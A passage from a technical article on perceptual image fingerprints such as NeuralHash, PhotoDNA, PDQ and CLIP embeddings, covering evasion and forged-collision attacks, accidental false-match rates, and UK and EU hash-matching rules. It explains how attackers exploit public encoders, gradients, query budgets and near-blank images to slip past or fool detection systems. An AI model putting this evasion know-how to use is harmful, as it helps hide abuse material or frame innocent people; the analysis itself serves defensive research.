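| More than 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |
| More than 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

An evader only has to move a copy past the platform's threshold, not make it look unrelated to the original. PDQ's recommended threshold of 30 bits is about 12% of the code, so the 64% in the first row is a much better guide than the 1% in the third. A platform could not simply adopt the 30% threshold, because that would be 77 bits, and Jain and colleagues estimated about a million false matches a day at 70 bits.

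There is still a case for the stricter test, because Jain and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the threshold or can estimate it well enough. An attacker who doesn't know it would want a safety margin and might aim for a change of 20% or 30%.

The PhotoDNA column is harder to interpret because Madden and colleagues counted differing bits, while real systems compare PhotoDNA codes as lists of whole numbers. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing a number by one can flip all eight bits. Some of PhotoDNA's apparent weakness may therefore come from counting bits.

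Madden and colleagues attribute part of the resistance they found to small, erratic jumps in the codes, which make estimates from a few queries unreliable. They suggest strengthening this effect by flipping some bits at random. Flipping 10% of the bits cut the best evasion rate at the 30% threshold from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. At the 10% threshold, the attack on PhotoDNA still succeeded every time. The flips also leave less tolerance for ordinary changes to genuine copies, such as recompression. For PDQ, 10% is about 26 bits, which leaves only four of the recommended 30.

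### What an attacker can learn from a real platform

When a platform computes fingerprints on its own servers, someone who uploads a picture may see the upload fail or their account close, but never sees the fingerprint. The platform can also limit the number of uploads and watch for long runs of nearly identical pictures. If the picture is illegal, each test risks a report to the authorities. Even the strictest study, with its 5,000 queries, gave the attacker more information than such a platform would, because each query returned a complete fingerprint.

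Attackers might try to get around such limits by building an imitation. Prokos and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the codes of PhotoDNA and PDQ, then made 30 collisions for that network. None worked on the real hashes, because the network was a poor copy. Secrecy can therefore give some protection, at least when a function is hard to imitate.

But secrecy protects a function only if outsiders cannot run it, and they can now run PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. An attacker can make any number of queries on a private computer and upload only the finished picture, so a limit on uploads makes little difference. Madden and colleagues ran the hashes on their own machines and say that slow software limited their number of queries.

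For these hashes, the large query budgets used by Jain and colleagues and by Prokos and colleagues are therefore more realistic. The 0.1 limit on visible change still makes sense for evasion, because the altered copy has to be worth looking at. The low query limit better suits a secret function run on a server, such as the second fingerprint Apple planned.

Encrypted services cannot scan on the server in the usual way, because the server cannot read the messages. Prokos and colleagues describe three alternatives, all of which move at least part of the work to the user's device:

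- The device holds the reference set and does the matching itself. Anyone who takes the software apart can then get both the function and the stored fingerprints, and can test pictures without the operator knowing.
- The device computes all or part of the fingerprint and sends the result to a server for comparison. The reference set stays private, but the operator receives a fingerprint of every picture.
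- The device and server compare fingerprints under encryption, as in Apple's plan. This hides the reference set and the results from the user, who still has the function.

All three give outsiders at least part of the fingerprinting function, which is the main thing an evader needs. They also make false matches more serious, because a false match on an encrypted service can expose a picture that the company was never supposed to see. A server that scans ordinary uploads already has the pictures, so sending one to a reviewer discloses nothing new to the company.

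A learned fingerprint can be exposed even if it stays on a private server. Training a good encoder (the network that computes the embeddings) is expensive, so a developer may build a private system around a public encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2. The developer can keep the reference set and threshold secret, but anyone can download the encoder and calculate its gradients. An attacker then has white-box access to the part that determines which pictures have similar embeddings. Small private modifications may not prevent the attack, since *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) reports collisions that carried over to other code lengths and model architectures.

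### Where the law calls for hash matching

Prokos and colleagues write that the hash-matching tools PhotoDNA and PDQ scan billions of pictures a year, and Madden and colleagues count more than 70 companies that use PhotoDNA. In the United States, providers must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Britain goes further and expects many services to look for it.

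The British rules come from the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces through codes of practice. In the first codes, Ofcom told high-risk services to use hash matching for child sexual abuse material, and it included smaller file-hosting and file-storage services because of their particular risk. The file-sharing service Pixeldrain adopted perceptual hash matching after Ofcom questioned its safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*.

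In May 2026, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* extended the recommendation to intimate pictures shared without consent. The UK government says the measure covers services with a medium or high risk of such abuse, including some small ones. It also applies to search engines, which can keep returning known images.

A further extension followed on 16 November 2026, with Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The new rules will require pornography sites to use hash matching to find child sexual abuse material, and other platforms to use it against terrorist material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). The government put the measures before Parliament the same day.

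A service that rejects the codes' recommended approach can show that it meets the same duty by other means, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*. Services that use perceptual hashes have to choose suitable settings, and Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* call for "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real copies that the system finds. A service that measures recall only on ordinary copies could report a good result and still miss most copies that someone has altered to evade detection.

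False matches also matter here because the department says platforms can remove a matching picture without anyone seeing it first. That spares moderators from looking at abuse, but it also leaves out the human check that would have been Apple's strongest protection against forged collisions.

The law in the European Union has moved in the other direction. A temporary exemption from the ePrivacy rules let messaging and email providers voluntarily scan private communications for child sexual abuse material, but it has lapsed, according to the website of the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that published *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The charity, which works to remove such material, wants the EU to restore the exemption. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that could have required messaging services to scan, but Prokos and colleagues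 note that it was unclear whether this would apply to encrypted services.

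## How often do unrelated images match by accident?

The attacks on NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ all used altered pictures, but collisions can also happen by accident. The rate of accidental collisions limits how large a reference set a system can use. For an ideal fingerprint, the number of bits determines this rate. Real fingerprints collide far more often, and their rate depends heavily on what the pictures show.

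### The birthday bound

The calculation is the same as in a well-known puzzle about how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The answer is only 23, which seems low because people tend to think about matches with one particular person, whereas any two people can match. A group of 23 people forms 253 pairs (da Silva, de Araújo and Barboza, 2026, *The Birthday Problem and the Birthday Person Problem*). In general, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of chances for a match grows roughly with the square of the number of people.

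Da Silva and colleagues contrast this with the chance that someone shares the birthday of one chosen person. In a room of 23, that chance is only about 6%, and it takes 253 other people to push it past 50%. Searching a collection for any two pictures with the same code is like looking for any shared birthday, while checking one upload against a reference set is like looking for a match to one person's birthday.

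An ideal 96-bit hash would produce each of its 2^96 possible codes equally often, so two different pictures would match with a probability of 2^-96. Since n pictures form about n²/2 pairs:

expected collisions ≈ (n² / 2) × 2^-96

For a 96-bit hash, the expected number of matching pairs reaches one half at 2^48 pictures, or about 281 trillion. A collision becomes more likely than not at about 1.18 times that number. The birthday bound is the rule that a hash of b bits should handle about 2^(b/2) items before a collision is likely.

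By the same reasoning, in any system with a known false-match probability p per pair, a false match becomes more likely than not at about 1.18/√p items. Daugman and Downing (2015), in *Searching for doppelgängers*, give the example of a face recognition system that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of people. A database of 38 people is then more likely than not to contain a false match.

### Allowing some bits to differ

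A system that accepts near matches gives each picture more codes to collide with. If it allows up to t differing bits out of b, the chance that two unrelated pictures match is:

p = [C(b, 0) + C(b, 1) + … + C(b, t)] / 2^b

C(b, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of b. With 96 bits and one allowed difference, 1 + 96 = 97 codes count as a match. *Memoryless Near-Collisions, Revisited* (Lamberger and Teufl, 2012) gives the corresponding birthday bound, which is 2^(b/2) divided by the square root of the number of matching codes. The table applies both formulas to an ideal 96-bit hash.

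| Differing bits allowed | Codes that count as a match | Chance that one pair matches | Approximate number of pictures before the first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^-29 | 281 trillion |
| 3 | 147,537 | 1.9 × 10^-24 | 730 billion |
| 8 | 146 billion | 1.8 × 10^-18 | 740 million |
| 10 | 12.7 trillion | 1.6 × 10^-16 | 79 million |

A picture's NeuralHash differs from its thumbnail's by about eight bits on average. Allowing that much difference, so that typical thumbnails still match, would greatly increase accidental matches even for a perfect 96-bit hash.

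The formula assumes that the bits are balanced (each is 1 for half of all pictures) and independent (knowing some does not help to predict the others). *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* provides a partial test of these assumptions by comparing about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs. If NeuralHash's bits were balanced and independent, the distances between unrelated pictures would have a standard deviation of 5.1% of the bits. The measured figure was 6.0%, which is what 69 balanced, independent bits would produce.

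The formula fails much more badly for false matches than this modest-looking loss suggests. The standard deviation mostly reflects typical pairs, which differ in about half their bits, while false matches come from the extreme edge of the distribution.

### Two accidental collisions in ImageNet

Roboflow (2021), a company that makes computer vision tools, searched for accidental collisions the day after the first deliberate one appeared. It computed the NeuralHash of 1,431,168 ImageNet pictures and set aside 8,272 exact duplicate files. Most of the remaining 595 matches were resized, cropped or watermarked copies that NeuralHash had correctly recognised. Only two pairs showed different things. One was a nail and a ski, and the other was a hatchet and a nematode, a kind of worm.

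Roboflow described this as two false matches in 2 trillion comparisons, but that total counts every pair twice. There were about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs, so the rate was about one in 500 billion. That is low, but an ideal 96-bit hash would have had almost no chance of producing a collision, and an ideal 69-bit hash would have had roughly a one-in-a-billion chance.

A convenient way to express such results is to ask how long an ideal hash would have to be to produce the same rate of false matches:

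effective bits = log₂(pairs compared / false matches)

For ImageNet, this gives about 39 effective bits out of 96. Two collisions are too few for a precise estimate, so the true figure could plausibly be between 37 and 42.

### Collisions between faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched among pictures that resemble one another much more closely. They used 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from the public CelebA collection and the same number of pictures without people from the PASS collection. They also tested blurred versions of the faces, because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide the identities of those shown.

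The pictures without people produced no NeuralHash collisions, but the unblurred faces produced 12, the first after about 70,000 photographs (roughly 2^16). The birthday bound for an ideal 96-bit hash is about four billion times higher.

A collection of 2^16 photographs contains about 2^31 pairs, so an ideal 96-bit hash would yield 2^31 × 2^-96 = 2^-65 expected collisions. NeuralHash produced one collision in 2^31 pairs, so it separates these faces about as well as an ideal 31-bit hash. The timing of the first collision is partly luck, but the full count of twelve collisions in 20.5 billion pairs gives nearly the same result, 30.7 effective bits.

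Blurring the faces caused more collisions. The most heavily blurred faces produced 270, the first after only about 3,100 pictures, which leaves about 26 effective bits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested a version of NeuralHash that Apple began shipping on Macs around the end of 2023. It produced 12 collisions among the unblurred faces, the same number as the earlier version, and more than 1,000 among the most heavily blurred ones.

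### Why faces collide more often than varied pictures

Two unblurred faces in CelebA were about 300 times as likely to collide as two pictures in ImageNet. PASS had no collisions, which fits the ImageNet result, because a collection of that size would contain only 0.04 collisions on average at ImageNet's rate.

Unbalanced bits explain part of the difference. If a bit equals 1 for a share q of the pictures, two pictures agree on it with probability q² + (1 − q)². That is 50% for a balanced bit, but 68% for a bit that equals 1 for 80% of the pictures. In the set without people, every bit equaled 1 for between 35% and 65% of the pictures. For the unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for the most heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

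Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that, for unblurred faces, this imbalance alone would lower the expected number of pictures before a collision from 2^48 to 2^43.5, which is still about 12 trillion. The first collision came after 70,000 pictures, so most of the shortfall must come from bits that depend on one another. For instance, if two bits always agree, the second doesn't help tell pictures apart.

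They also measured how often each pair of bits agreed. Independent, balanced bits should agree about half the time. For the unblurred faces, 14% of the pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the pictures without people. This test doesn't fully separate dependence from imbalance, because two bits that are both usually 1 will often agree even if they are independent. But the gap between 12 trillion and 70,000 is far too large for imbalance to explain.

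This is probably because portraits share a layout, with a face of similar size near the middle. Their embeddings then lie close together, so few of NeuralHash's 96 planes pass between them. Blurring removes much of the remaining detail that could distinguish the faces.

A similar effect on a smaller scale could explain why even ImageNet yields only 39 effective bits. In tests on the pictures without people, the bits looked nearly balanced and independent, but such tests average over a whole collection and can miss a small group of similar pictures. Both ImageNet collisions involved objects on plain backgrounds. Suppose that 1% of a collection consists of such pictures, that any two of them match with a probability of one in 100 million, and that no other pairs match. Only one pair in 10,000 would consist of two pictures from this group, so the overall match rate would be one in a trillion,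 or about 40 effective bits. Within the group, the hash would have fewer than 27 effective bits.

The number of effective bits therefore depends on both the hash and the image collection. A company that tests its fingerprints on varied pictures cannot assume the same false-match rate for portraits, scanned documents or screenshots.

### PhotoDNA's longer code does not prevent this

PhotoDNA's code is 12 times as long as NeuralHash's, but PhotoDNA has to accept near matches because two copies of a picture rarely get identical codes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it on the unblurred faces. At a match threshold of 150, they found one false match, after about 130,000 (2^17) photographs. At a threshold of 175, they found 32, the first after about 25,000 (2^14.6) photographs.

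CelebA also contains at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that a good system should match, so the researchers could estimate missed matches. The table combines their results with Roboflow's.

| Pictures | Match rule | Pairs compared | False matches | Effective bits | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NeuralHash, identical codes | 1.02 trillion | 2 | 39 | Not measured |
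| Pictures without people | NeuralHash, identical codes | 20.5 billion | 0 | Probably 33 or more | Not measured |
| Unblurred faces | NeuralHash, identical codes | 20.5 billion | 12 | 31 | 65% |
| Unblurred faces | PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 20.5 billion | 1 | 34 | 24% |
| Unblurred faces | PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 20.5 billion | 32 | 29 | 18% |

At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA did better than NeuralHash on both kinds of error, but its advantage in false matches is uncertain because it rests on a single event. At 175, it produced more false matches than NeuralHash despite its much longer code.

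Earlier tests had suggested that these thresholds produced no false matches. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with one another, and 600 varied pictures with a collection of 160,000. He found no false matches at 150 or 175 and recommended that range as a compromise, but warned that real databases might require a lower threshold.

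The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Steinebach's tests covered about 2 million and 96 million pairs. At the rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for a threshold of 175, those tests would have produced about 0.003 and 0.15 false matches on average, so Steinebach would probably have found none even if the higher rate applied. Prokos and colleagues had even less evidence for their PhotoDNA threshold, since their 157 photographs form only 12,246 pairs.

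### What happens as the reference set grows

If the reference set contains N items and each comparison has a false-match probability of p, an unrelated upload will produce this many false matches on average:

expected false matches per upload = N × p

With ten million stored items and a p of one in a billion, the expected number of false matches per upload is 0.01, or one for every 100 uploads. A service that checks a million files a day would get about 10,000 false matches daily. The rule matters as much for repositories of provenance records as for CSAM scanning. At Kazempourradi and colleagues' upper limit of one false match in ten million comparisons, each search of a ten-million-item repository would still return one false match on average.

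In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, Daugman derives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single comparison gives a false match and N is the number of comparisons. This is close to N × p when that product is small. A system that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 has an 18% chance of at least one false match when it checks a picture against a database of 200, and an 86% chance with a database of 2,000. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Without that assumption, the average number of false matches is still N × p, but they may be concentrated on a few pictures.

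The rule also shows why a false-match rate per picture means little without the size of the reference set. Apple reported three false matches among 100 million photographs but did not say how many fingerprints it had compared them with. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* criticizes Apple for leaving this out and for not saying what the photographs showed. At ImageNet's rate, a reference set of about 15,000 pictures would produce Apple's figure. A set of a million would give two false matches per million photographs, twice the rate Apple had assumed as its worst case.

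The rate for faces is much harder to reconcile with Apple's test. At that rate, Apple would have seen about 1,200 false matches instead of three, even with only 20,000 stored fingerprints. Apple's photographs were therefore probably much more varied than those in CelebA, or differed more from the stored images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, and they had no access to abuse material for a more direct test. Their results show what can happen when uploads and stored images are all similar portraits, but do not give a rate for an ordinary photo library.

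The same caution applies to their large-scale estimates. They project that 5.5% of the pictures in a collection of 100 million unblurred faces would share a NeuralHash with a different picture. This is the N × p rule with N equal to 100 million, since every picture is compared with all the others. A portrait checked against 300,000 stored portraits would have about a one in 5,700 chance of a false match, which would still mean about 175,000 false matches per billion portraits uploaded.

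Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also dispute a claim, repeated by the European Commission, that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is at most one in 50 billion. At a threshold of 150, they measured about one false match in 20 billion comparisons, which is not far from the claimed rate if that rate is per comparison. But the original requirement for PhotoDNA applied the limit to each picture checked. At the measured rate, checking a portrait against 300,000 stored ones would produce a false match for about one portrait in 70,000.

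An operator can offset the extra false matches from a growing reference set by making the match threshold stricter. This works very well in iris recognition, which turns the pattern of an eye into a long code without machine learning. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* reports that lowering the permitted share of differing bits from 33% to 29% cuts the chance of a false match from one in 4 million to one in 13 billion. With PhotoDNA, the stricter threshold removed nearly all the false matches between faces, but it also increased the number of missed copies. An operator cannot make the threshold stricter in a NeuralHash system that already requires identical codes.

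## Why do learned representations give different inputs the same code?

Portraits collide by accident because their embeddings lie close together. An attacker can also give a photograph of a protest march the same code as a completely different picture, for two other reasons. Such collisions must exist because a code is much shorter than a picture, and they are easy to find because a network's output changes smoothly and predictably when its input changes slightly.

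### Why collisions must exist

NeuralHash reads a picture as 360 × 360 pixels with three colour values each, or 388,800 numbers. At eight bits per number, there are 2^3,110,400 possible pictures but only 2^96 codes, so an average of 2^3,110,304 pictures share each code. Nearly all of these pictures look like random noise, but some could look like ordinary photographs.

When there are more possible inputs than codes, at least two inputs must share a code. This is the pigeonhole principle, and it applies to cryptographic hashes too. A cryptographic hash is secure because its collisions are hard to find. For a well-designed hash with b-bit codes, finding a file with a given code should take about 2^b guesses.

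The principle does not apply to every learned representation. A language model turns text built from a finite vocabulary into lists of real numbers, and there are enough such lists for every possible prompt to get a different one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that when a standard language model's training starts from random parameters, there is zero probability that any two different prompts produce the same final state. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

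But the theorem is about exactly equal states, whereas most oversight tools check whether two states are close enough. A tool that rounds a state's numbers to bits or applies a match threshold will treat some different states as the same, so it can have collisions even if the model it examines has none.

### Why they are easy to find

Changing one letter of a phrase scrambles its MD5 code, so a failed guess gives no hint about what to try next. A network does give hints. If someone makes a small change Δ to a picture x, its embedding f(x) becomes roughly:

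f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + J × Δ

J is a table of how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each colour value in the picture. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) used this approximation to explain collisions in CLIP and in ImageBind, a related model that embeds several kinds of data.

For NeuralHash, J would have 128 rows and 388,800 columns, so moving the embedding in a chosen way means satisfying 128 equations with 388,800 adjustable values. These equations normally have infinitely many solutions, and some may change the picture too faintly to notice. For the same reason, a picture can change in at least 388,672 independent directions with almost no effect on its embedding.

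Tiny changes also add up. Suppose that changing any one colour value across its full range can move one number in the embedding by 0.001. If an attacker shifts every colour value by one step out of 255, choosing each direction so that the effects add, the number moves by about 1.5. If the shifts are random, most of them cancel out and the number typically moves by only about 0.002. So the random noise from compression can leave a code unchanged, while deliberate noise of the same strength changes it completely.

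### The approximate linearity of NeuralHash

The approximation could break down for larger changes, but for NeuralHash something close to it holds surprisingly well. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, blended pairs of unrelated pictures in different proportions:

blend = α × first picture + (1 − α) × second picture

The share of bits in the blend's code that matched each original's code changed roughly in proportion to α. Ideally, the blend's code would look unrelated to both originals' codes until the blend itself looked the same as one of the originals.

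NeuralHash sets each of its 96 bits according to which side of a plane a picture's embedding falls on. About 48 of these planes separate two unrelated pictures. If the embedding moved in a straight line as one picture was blended into the other, it would cross each separating plane once, flipping one bit each time. An even blend would then differ from each original in about 24 bits.

This regularity helps an attacker who cannot see inside the model. In all 10,000 trials, Bhatia and Meng found a blend whose code differed from the first picture's. The blends usually looked almost the same as that picture, with an average structural similarity of 0.981. However, a single changed bit counted as success, as in the basic evasion test on NeuralHash.

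Bhatia and Meng's search for collisions was less successful. They tried to match 150 target codes but never did so exactly, although their blends agreed with the targets on about 80% of the bits. They compare this with the 50% expected of one random picture, but their search tried about 1,100 blends per target, and the best of 1,100 random codes would agree on about 66% of the bits by luck. The search clearly beat luck, but a system that required identical codes would have rejected every blend.

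As a fix, Bhatia and Meng suggested passing the 96-bit code through SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Codes that nearly match the target then look unrelated to it, which made the search for collisions much less effective. But pictures with the same NeuralHash still get the same final code, and Bhatia and Meng acknowledge that evasion works as well as before. The fix also prevents a system from accepting genuine copies whose codes differ by a few bits.

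### Too sensitive and too invariant

A network is too invariant if it ignores changes that matter to a person, and this permits collisions. It can also be too sensitive, responding to changes that do not matter to a person, which permits evasion.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that an image classifier can give different-looking pictures the same scores. They built a classifier that could also run backwards, from its output to a picture. Its output consisted of scores for 1,000 categories and many other numbers that played no part in choosing a category. They combined the scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked much like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as common ones,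 and an ordinary network failed in the same way when they attacked it with gradients.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to pick the right label but not for using all the relevant evidence. Similarly, contrastive training doesn't directly constrain how a model encodes pictures unlike those it was trained on.

A targeted collision can exploit excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance at once. NeuralHash was too sensitive to the alteration of the protest march photograph, since its code changed even though it still looks like the original. NeuralHash was also too invariant, since it gave the altered photograph the same code as a picture that looks nothing like it.

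### Can reducing one fault worsen the other?

Adversarial training is a common remedy for excessive sensitivity. The trainer keeps generating small changes that fool the network and teaches it to ignore them. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to invariance errors than undefended ones.

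Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trace these collisions to a mismatch between pixel distance and human judgement. Changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while slightly brightening the whole image can be a larger total change and still leave it a 3. A classifier that ignores every change up to the size of the brightening will therefore miss the new digit, but if it ignores only changes smaller than the one that makes a 5, the brightening may still fool it. Avoiding both errors would require a distance measure that always agrees with people, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the recognition task itself.

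They tested the argument on the handwritten digits in MNIST. An automated method altered 100 digits, typically by changing about 25 pixels, and at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 55 of them. An undefended classifier gave the new label to 80% of the digits that people relabelled, compared with 27% to 58% for five defended classifiers. Even a classifier with a proven guarantee against changes up to a certain size matched the human label on only 12% of a set of digits altered by hand within that limit.

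It is less clear that the trade-off applies to fingerprints. Loosening a match threshold does reduce missed matches and increase false ones, but Tramèr and colleagues studied final classifications. They write that their argument "implies nothing about the model's feature layers", which are the layers that produce embeddings.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that adversarial training can reduce both faults in embeddings. They tested whether models could pick which of two pictures people would consider more similar to a third. One version of CLIP chose correctly 85.1% of the time on ordinary pictures but never when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. After adversarial training, it scored 91.1% on ordinary pictures and 71.8% under attack.

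Croce and colleagues also started from a plain grey picture and adjusted it to match a photograph's embedding. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP but showed recognisable content from the photograph with the adversarially trained version.

This means that fingerprint designers can sometimes reduce one fault without accepting more of the other. It does not refute the argument about pixel distance, because changes of 4 steps are usually too small to alter what a picture shows.

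### Model metamers

Researchers have also looked for excessive invariance without any attack in mind. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used model metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a model. To make each one, they adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural picture or recording. They then asked people to identify the result. If a model ignored only what people ignore, people should have recognised its metamers.

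People could often recognise metamers from the early layers of ten standard vision models, but for metamers from the last layers, their choices among 16 categories were close to random. The models still classified these images as the original object. Two speech-recognition models gave similar results, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

The results most relevant to fingerprints come from four vision models trained without labels, three of them by a contrastive method like NeuralHash's. People could barely recognise these models' late-layer metamers either, so the fault does not depend on training with labels.

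Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. Later work suggests this benefit is uneven. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that changed a network's representation at a chosen layer as much as possible while barely affecting its response to a category. People and other networks recognised the images from an adversarially trained network more easily than those from a standard one when the pixels were varied, but much of that advantage disappeared when a deep layer was varied.

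Many of these invariances are specific to one model. Feather and colleagues found that metamers that other models failed to recognise were usually hard for people to recognise too. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, 2025) generated images that matched the late layers of four convolutional networks at once. These images were recognisable, unlike those matched to a single network. The same method failed with four standard vision transformers, a newer type of network, so combining several models does not always remove their shared errors.

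### Different pictures with the same CLIP embedding

Metamers usually look like noise, but the same fault can affect pictures that look normal. Salman and colleagues used the encoder's gradients to alter photographs too slightly for a person to notice, giving them almost the same embeddings as completely different pictures. This worked for every image they tried.

In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a white image instead of a photograph. They chose small changes using up to 50,000 similarity scores per target, without gradients. To match a caption in CLIP, they changed an average of about 440 of the image's 150,528 colour values. The image still looked nearly blank, but its average similarity to the caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the category.

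The intended caption ranked first among 1,000 for 94.1% of the images. The same method succeeded for 85.8% of the targets in DINOv3, a newer version of the image-only model DINOv2. Random changes to the same number of values did little better than chance, so the effect depends on choosing the changes carefully.

Gupta and colleagues then added 1,000 nearly blank images to 1.28 million real photographs. When they searched for each category by its caption, the image made for that category ranked first in 32.1% of searches.

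These results are stronger evidence that searches by subject can be fooled than that copy detection can. The targets were captions or averages of many photographs, and matching a single photograph in CLIP was substantially harder. Ranking first in a search is also easier than passing a strict match threshold. Compressing, cropping, blurring or resizing the images disrupted the effect, so a service that routinely does this to uploads might defeat these particular images by accident.

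The tests also show that not all models are approximately linear. When Gupta and colleagues gradually blended a nearly blank image with a real photograph of its target category, the similarity to the target often fell sharply before rising again. An attacker can still find a collision in such a model by testing small changes, but can't predict the result of a large blend as easily as with NeuralHash.

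### Is learning the cause?

*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) directly compares learned and hand-designed hashes. The hand-designed hashes were aHash, which compares each part of a shrunken picture with the picture's average brightness; dHash, which compares neighbouring parts; and pHash, which uses wave patterns much as PDQ does. The learned hashes converted the embeddings of six image classifiers to bits. For each hash, the researchers tried to produce exact collisions between pairs of ImageNet pictures, with full access to the hashing method.

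| 256-bit hash | Type | Lightly altered copies correctly identified | Exact collisions produced | Average pixel difference (L2 loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | Hand-designed | 61% | 100% | 0.032 |
| dHash | Hand-designed | 62% | 97% | 0.022 |
| pHash | Hand-designed | 61% | 97% | 0.030 |
| AlexNet | Learned | 77% | 94% | 0.004 |
| ResNet, three sizes | Learned | 86–87% | 100% | 0.001 |
| EfficientNet, two sizes | Learned | 84–88% | 96–100% | 0.001 |

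Hand-designed hashes can have this weakness too. Their final step, which turns numbers into bits, has no useful gradient, but the resizing and arithmetic before it do. Any fingerprint that tolerates small changes must give similar pictures similar results, and an attacker can use that similarity to guide the search for a collision.

Learning may still make collisions less visible, since the learned hashes needed much smaller pixel differences. But structural similarity to the original pictures was higher for aHash (0.76) than for the learned hashes (0.61 to 0.66), which suggests the opposite. All of these scores are well below the 0.96 that Struppek and colleagues achieved with NeuralHash, so the success rates were high partly because the attacks were allowed to alter the pictures visibly.

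The study also tested whether a collision made for one hash transfers to another. If two pictures produce the same result at any step of a hash, every later step gives the same result too. All three hand-designed hashes begin by shrinking the picture in a similar way, so two pictures that look the same after shrinking can collide in all of them. Likewise, a collision in a public encoder can carry over to a private system built around it.

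Transfer also worked well between networks of the same family, but it was strongest when the researchers matched early layers. The altered pictures then tended to turn into the target, so some of these matches were hardly collisions between different images.

Attacks transferred very poorly between learned and hand-designed hashes. Gupta and colleagues likewise found weak transfer between CLIP and DINOv3, and even between two versions of CLIP that divide pictures into patches of different sizes. An attack built against one model is therefore much more likely to work on another if the two share a component than if they only do the same job.

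### When the weakness carries over to another tool

Accidental errors can occur in any tool that compares representations. For deliberate collisions and evasion to become a practical problem, four conditions have to hold:

1. Someone who wants to cause an error controls the input, or enough of it to affect the representation. An attacker cannot use a carefully chosen pixel change if the tool only receives pictures straight from a trusted camera.
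2. That person can learn about the representation. They might have the whole model, a public encoder inside it, or the ability to submit many inputs and see the scores. A bare yes or no reveals less, and a strict limit on attempts reduces it further.
3. The error benefits them. A false match and a missed match usually help different people, so a tool may face a serious threat from one and little from the other.
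4. No independent check catches the error before it has an effect. A second fingerprint built on the same encoder is a poor check because it can make the same mistake. A fingerprint that works differently is better, as is a person who examines the original item.

NeuralHash shows why each kind of error needs its own assessment. Someone hiding a known image would have met all four conditions, because Apple's other checks began only after a match. Someone trying to frame an innocent person might have met the first three, but Apple would still have checked the forged matches with a second fingerprint and a human reviewer.

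## Can provenance records be lost or attached to the wrong content?

Provenance lookup is the oversight tool most like Apple's photo scanning, because both compare a file's fingerprint with a stored reference set. A missed match leaves a picture without its provenance record, and a false match attaches a different picture's record to it. Attackers have more reason to forge a match here than they did with NeuralHash, because a forged match can give a fake someone else's credentials.

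### A record tied to exact bytes

C2PA is a standard for signed records, called manifests, of a file's origin and edits. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a manifest consists of statements about such things as how the file originated, which device captured it and what edits followed. The software or device that creates the manifest signs it digitally, so changing a statement later invalidates the signature. A cryptographic hash, which C2PA calls a hard binding, ties the manifest to its file and reveals when someone has altered the picture or moved the manifest to a different one.

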